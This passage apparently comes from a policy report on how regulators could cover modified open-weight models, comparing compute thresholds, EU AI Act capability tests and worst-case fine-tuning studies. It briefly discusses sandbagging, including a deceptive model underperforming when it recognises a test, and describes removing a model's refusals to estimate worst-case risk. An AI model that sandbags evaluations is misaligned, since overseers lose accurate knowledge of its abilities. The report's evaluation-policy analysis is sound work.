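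A rule on agent systems is meant for cases like the Darwin Gödel Machine, an evolutionary loop that runs unattended for two weeks. It is hard to word the rule so that it doesn't also cover other agent systems.

| Case | AI proposes the change | It changes its own system | The change lasts | Runs without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic prompt tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Hyperparameter search | Only if an agent picks the settings | Only if the agent runs on the model being trained | Yes | Usually |
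| Coding agent that edits its tools | Yes | Yes | If it saves them | Often |
| Two-week evolutionary loop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Prompt tuning and the evolutionary loop get almost the same answers, so the statute would need some measure of size to separate them. A minimum running time of one week would include the Darwin Gödel Machine, which gained 30 points on its benchmark, but exclude the 40-hour run that gained 42 points on Polyglot. People could also shorten a long run by renting more chips. A minimum cost of $10,000 would likewise include the first run and exclude the second. A minimum number of rounds would work even less well, because the Polyglot run produced only 24 new agents, while a prompt tuner can try hundreds of wordings in an afternoon.

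Requiring human approval between rounds would not help much either. Someone could approve 80 changes in a few minutes without reading them, so a regulator would have to decide what counts as a real review. The statute could cover only loops that greatly improve a system's abilities, but someone would have to test the system, and the person running the loop would not know in advance whether to register.

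A vague definition does less harm if the duty falls only on large companies that already report to a regulator. A company could list the loops it runs and explain which ones it considers routine, and the regulator could ask about the rest. That would combine an activity rule with Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, and like that approach it would miss small groups such as the one with Model M. A general duty to register would in theory cover that group, but in practice it would mostly bring in law-abiding companies that tune prompts, because a regulator would see almost no sign of a private run on eight GPUs.

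## Capability evaluations as a backstop for modified models

A capability trigger is a rule that applies when a system passes a test of what it can do, regardless of how much compute it used. If the test includes the scaffold, it can detect an improvement that leaves the weights unchanged. It can also distinguish a loop that doubles an agent's abilities from one that makes a chatbot more polite. But somebody has to run the test, and the person who modified the model may have no reason to.

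### The steps of a capability trigger

Suppose lawmakers are worried about systems that can improve other AI models without human help. They could set up a trigger in five steps:

1. Choose the ability, here fine-tuning a language model without help.
2. Choose tasks that measure it. PostTrainBench would do, since it gives an agent ten hours on one GPU to improve a small base model.
3. Bring out the best the system can do, by fine-tuning it for such tasks, giving it good tools and allowing plenty of inference.
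4. Compare the result with a fixed level, say an average score of 30 per cent.
5. Attach a duty to reaching that level, such as securing the weights or reporting to a regulator.

The third step, elicitation, can decide whether a model reaches the trigger. GLM-4.7 scored no better than the base models' 7.5 per cent in a general-purpose coding tool, but reached 33.4 per cent inside ANDES. The same weights would therefore be far below the trigger in the first test and above it in the second.

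Passing a test is also stronger evidence about a model's abilities than failing it. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a hundred independent attempts will all fail 90 per cent of the time. The tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. At the earlier price of $0.40 per attempt for Model M, that costs $1,200 per task. Heim and Koessler add that small changes in a prompt's wording can change the result a great deal, and that researchers disagree about what an adequate evaluation is.

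### When to test

The most useful time to test an open-weight model is before release, because the developer can still decide not to publish the weights. But people find better ways of using a model later. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act acknowledges that a model's full range of capabilities may become clearer only after it reaches the market. The European Commission expects providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks throughout the model's life, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions, but Model M's developer has no such duty.

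Testing after every modification suits a company that releases a few versions a year, but not a self-improvement loop. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests that running one benchmark should cost at most about $1,000. At that price, running one benchmark after each of 5,000 rounds on Model M would cost $5 million, more than three times the $1.5 million spent on training.

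A developer could instead test after a set amount of progress. Heim and Koessler say companies can decide when to test using effective compute, which adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms, and they cite the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They advise regulators against using it for now because there is no agreed way to measure it. A measure of training progress would not reflect a new scaffold, so developers would still need to test at fixed dates.

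Self-improvement loops already include a lot of testing. Evaluation took 22 per cent of the GPU time in the Athanor campaign, and a regulator could ask for such results without adding much work. But a loop normally tests only the ability it is meant to improve. In RSI Arena, nineteen GPU-hours of training produced a model that gives more useful help with harmful requests, though nobody had asked for one. Safety tests therefore have to cover abilities that the loop was not meant to improve.

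### Europe's capability test

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model has systemic risk if suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has such capabilities. In principle, a modified Model M could therefore come under the heavier rules while far below that threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider's duties begin as soon as the model meets this capability condition.

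A provider may not know that this has happened. The Commission had not yet specified the technical tools when it published the guidelines in July 2025. The guidelines list only two events that oblige a provider to notify the Commission, which are crossing 10^25 FLOP and modifying a model that already has high-impact capabilities by more than the one-third rule allows. Neither applies to Model M.

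The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the EU AI Act's scientific panel. The criteria in the act's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute, which the Commission may infer from cost, time or energy use. Heim and Koessler note that the list also includes capabilities and the number of users. The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the designation, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

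A provider whose model has crossed the compute threshold can use benchmark results or forecasts to argue to the European Commission that the model is not among the most advanced. The burden of proof is on the provider, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model. This is sensible for open-weight models, since anyone can fine-tune them to stop refusing requests.

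The European test is a limited backstop for modified models because its standard rises as the most advanced models improve. The European Commission says that the level required for high-impact capabilities depends on the most advanced models at the time.

Hobbhahn and colleagues show how such a moving standard might work. They ran 33 models on four benchmarks and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between the models. With scores written as fractions, the result is

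score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25.

The benchmarks cover general knowledge, graduate science, competition mathematics and programming. The illustrative cut-off is GPT-4o's score of 0.99.

Suppose Model M gets 70, 42, 50 and 80 per cent, for a score of 0.68. If fine-tuning raises its mathematics result to 65 per cent, its score rises to 1.02 and passes the cut-off. But Hobbhahn and colleagues say that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference. An early version of o1 scored 2.79 in their test. If that were the cut-off, the improved Model M would fall far below it, although its capabilities would be the same.

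A threshold that rises as newer models improve is reasonable for a rule meant to find the frontier. It is unsuitable as a backstop against a particular danger, because an ability to attack power grids remains dangerous even when newer models are better at it. Relying on a basket of benchmarks is also a weakness here, since a gain in mathematics can push a model over the threshold while a gain in hacking may hardly affect its score.

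### Deciding when a modified model is new

A regulator may also want to know whether a modification has produced a new model, even one that is not at the frontier. Under the one-third rule, the answer depends on compute. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose measuring how much the model's behaviour has changed.

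Their preferred method estimates each model's level in four broad cognitive domains and adds up the absolute differences. They also consider using only the largest difference. The table applies both measures to three invented changes to Model M.

| Change to Model M | Change in the four domains | Sum of differences | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One targeted fine-tune | 0, 0, 0, +1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
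| General improvement | +0.3 in each | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Three groups in turn, each improving one domain | +0.4, +0.4, +0.4, 0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because successive changes add up, as long as they do not cancel each other out. This suits a chain of modifications by different groups. But if the threshold were 1.1, the targeted fine-tune would not count as a new model, even though it had by far the largest effect on any one domain. The method is meant to find broad changes, as the researchers accept, but fine-tuning with little compute mostly produces targeted ones.

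Their second method compares the two models' answers question by question. It uses a statistic called CAPA,

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach by chance. If the original gets 60 per cent of four-option questions right and the modified version 80 per cent, the expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.51. If they actually agree on 75 per cent, κ is 0.49, where 1 would mean identical answers. A regulator could look for narrow changes by using questions about a dangerous field. But a low κ shows only that the models answer differently, so the regulator would also have to check whether the new answers are better. A high κ doesn't prove that the modified model is safe either, because its answers may have changed only on the few hardest questions.

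Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the threshold to policymakers and report no results from real pairs of models, but they describe an experiment that could support a rule based on compute. Researchers would apply one method, such as LoRA fine-tuning, to several models at different strengths and measure the change in behaviour. If compute, cost or the amount of data predicted that change well, a regulator could use that predictor instead of measuring the change directly. The Commission has published no such evidence for its one-third figure.

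They treat prompts, scaffolds and repeated sampling as changes to the system that leave the model unmodified. Comparing the bare models before and after a scaffold-rewriting loop would therefore give a difference of zero. Their formulas could in principle compare whole agents, but the result would not show that the model was new.

They also know of no technique for calculating in advance the most that a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour, and they do not expect one soon. This weakens the Commission's assumption that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, at least if foreseeing them depends on calculation.

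### Testing the model as others could improve it

A developer can still modify the model before release and test the result. OpenAI did this in 2025 before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight model should cover a reasonable range of the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify it.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) based the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* on a hypothetical skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on GPU time but could not train such a model from scratch. A modifier of Model M would reach the European one-third threshold after spending $1.5 million on fine-tuning, so a test on this scale could cover much of the fine-tuning that the European rule leaves free of duties.

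The researchers first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing harmful requests. They then used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Its biology results improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer, but its cybersecurity results hardly changed. Overall, the fine-tuned versions remained below OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had already rated below "High" in both fields, meaning it would not significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High either, and OpenAI released it.

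Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and found that it might add slightly to what people could already do in biology. They did not fine-tune the other models, so the comparison probably understates those models' worst-case abilities. They warn against judging releases only by what each one adds. If every new model is allowed to exceed the best existing one by five points, ten releases can add fifty points without any of them seeming important. Judging each release against a fixed danger level avoids this problem.

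Self-improvement is the third risk category in OpenAI's framework, but the researchers did not test it. They wrote that gpt-oss was not close to High in this category and that further fine-tuning was unlikely to raise its self-improvement abilities much. This was plausible because gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. The cybersecurity results are consistent with this, since another round of training changed them little.

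The results are less reassuring about scaffolds. Most of the model's cybersecurity failures were general ones, such as managing time badly, struggling with tools and giving up on promising approaches. A better scaffold may help with these. The researchers tried other ways to improve the scores, including letting the model choose among several next steps, but none added more than four percentage points. They acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple and that more elaborate ones had done better in other studies. They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. That many attempts may be practical on an attacker's own machine but would risk discovery on a live system.

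A company threshold such as OpenAI's High constrains the company's decisions. High helped determine whether OpenAI published gpt-oss, but it places no duty on anyone who downloads the weights. If a test a year later gave a worse result, OpenAI could not recall the downloaded copies.

### How long a safety margin lasts

Heim and Koessler's margin of about an order of magnitude is meant for compute thresholds. If a regulator thought models became dangerous at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, the margin would lower the threshold to 10^24, which would cover Model M. Because the margin is stated in equivalent pre-training compute, it would cover a compute-equivalent gain of up to ten.

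On some tasks, inference-time search uses up this margin immediately. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that search could give Model M a 28-fold gain on graduate science. On most language tasks the gain is only about tenfold, which the margin would just cover, leaving no room for later improvements in fine-tuning.

The margin in a capability test is the gap between the tester's best result and the level that triggers a duty. How long that margin lasts depends on how good the tester's methods were. A developer that had used the best PostTrainBench agent of March 2026 to imitate future modifiers would have underestimated what they could do eight months later by 16 points.

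The vendors' instruct models score higher still, so a developer that used its own best methods would have had a higher estimate from the start. Even that may not be enough, since the Athanor agents matched the vendor's instruct version. However, the vendor was building a general-purpose assistant, not trying to maximize scores on those tests. OpenAI's worst-case study did train for particular fields, so its estimate should last longer.

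Scaffolds can use up a margin faster if the tester gave the model only basic tools, as Qwen's gain on Polyglot suggests. Wang and colleagues' results on Terminal-Bench suggest that a later scaffold would add less if the model had been tested with good tools and many attempts.

On this evidence, developers should not rely on a margin for more than about six months without a new test. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend the same interval for updating their benchmarks and cut-offs. Developers cannot recall published weights, but they can use a new test to warn people who need to prepare defences and to inform their decision about the next model.

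### What tests get wrong

Hobbhahn and colleagues' own example includes a clear case of poor elicitation. DeepSeek-V3 ranked fifth of the 33 models, with a score of 1.83. DeepSeek-R1, the same company's reasoning model, ranked 31st with −2.66 because it repeatedly ran out of tokens before answering. R1's post-training had taught it to reason at length, and the test settings made this look like a loss of ability.

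The paper describes its example as a proof of concept with known failures, but the example shows what can happen to modified models. To save money, the paper suggests starting with MMLU-Pro and stopping if a model scores below 65 per cent. R1 scored 49.9 and would have needed no further tests. The paper also standardises the settings and does not require the best possible scaffold, because its aim is to rank models, whereas a safety test for open weights has to look for each model's maximum performance.

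Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is harder to correct. A developer may train a model to do badly on a test, or choose weak settings. Heim and Koessler add that a deceptive model might itself underperform, which it could do if it recognised the test. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest secret questions, a ban on training with test questions, and giving priority to the regulator's result if the regulator gets a better score with the same methods. They also expect companies to avoid low scores to protect their reputations. That may be true of mathematics, but a low score for helping with weapons improves a company's reputation. Fine-tuning a model on similar tasks may reveal a hidden ability, since the training rewards success, but it is not guaranteed to.

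Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose dropping a benchmark when the three best models are within a percentage point of the maximum score. Their suggested basket includes part of SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. Saturation is a less serious problem for a trigger at a fixed level than for a test that ranks the newest models, because a benchmark on which the best models score 99 per cent can still show whether Model M has reached 60. Faulty questions and leaked answers are a problem for both.

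Worst-case tests can be affordable for smaller developers. Spending a million dollars would add 22 per cent to the $4.5 million cost of training Model M, but a campaign like Athanor, scaled up to Model M, would take about 31,000 GPU-hours and cost $56,000 at the earlier price. The $580 scaffold run would cost perhaps $8,000 on a model with thirteen times as many active parameters. Together, the campaign and the scaffold run would cost about 1.4 per cent as much as the original training, not counting the improving agents' inference or the experts who build and check the tests. This search would be less thorough than OpenAI's but much better than testing only the released version.

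### Who tests a private modification

A group that improves Model M on its own machines may never test it for dangerous abilities. If it does, it has no general duty to report the result, and a malicious group would have strong reason to hide it.

If the group publishes its model, others can test it. Running one $1,000 benchmark on each of the 191,072 fine-tuned models in Laufer and colleagues' data would cost $191 million, so a regulator or hosting site would have to choose which models to test. It could start with those that many people download, or whose reported scores are far higher than those of the models they were built from. If the modifier has placed the model on the European market, the Commission could treat a large gain in capabilities as a significant modification, which would make the modifier a provider. The Commission could then designate the model as posing systemic risk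 if its capabilities were comparable to those of frontier models.

None of this helps if the group keeps the model to itself. The only test that could make a difference then is the one the original developer ran before release, and only if the developer was willing to withhold the weights. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach High capability if progress continues. They call for methods for making models resist harmful fine-tuning and for investment in society's defences against biological and cyber threats. Better defences would help even when nobody else knows that a modified model exists.

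### Compute to decide who tests, capability to decide what follows

Heim and Koessler would use compute as a first filter before capability tests. They argue that a rough measure should lead only to inexpensive or provisional duties, such as notification and testing, while more accurate measures can justify costly safeguards. European law already works this way for online platforms. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users must assess its systemic risks, but the user count does not determine which measures it has to take.

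| | Compute trigger | Capability trigger |
|---|---|---|
| When the answer is available | Before training, from the planned size and data | Once there is a model to test |
| Cost of finding out | A calculation | From $1,000 for a benchmark to over $1 million for a worst-case study |
| Effect of a new scaffold | None | A higher score, if the test includes the scaffold |
| Usual mistakes | Covers harmless models and misses efficient ones | Misses abilities that the tester failed to bring out |

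Using a compute trigger to decide which models get a capability test keeps the number of tests manageable, but any model the trigger leaves out is never tested. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, but they propose a threshold meant to identify only the most advanced models. That threshold will leave out Model M, even though other people may improve it.

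The threshold for testing could be lower than the threshold for the heavier duties. At 10^24 FLOP, Model M's developer would have to test the model before release, including versions it had fine-tuned and given better scaffolds. If the tests found nothing above a fixed danger level, the developer could publish the weights and would only have to repeat the tests periodically. If they found something above that level, the developer could still withhold the model.
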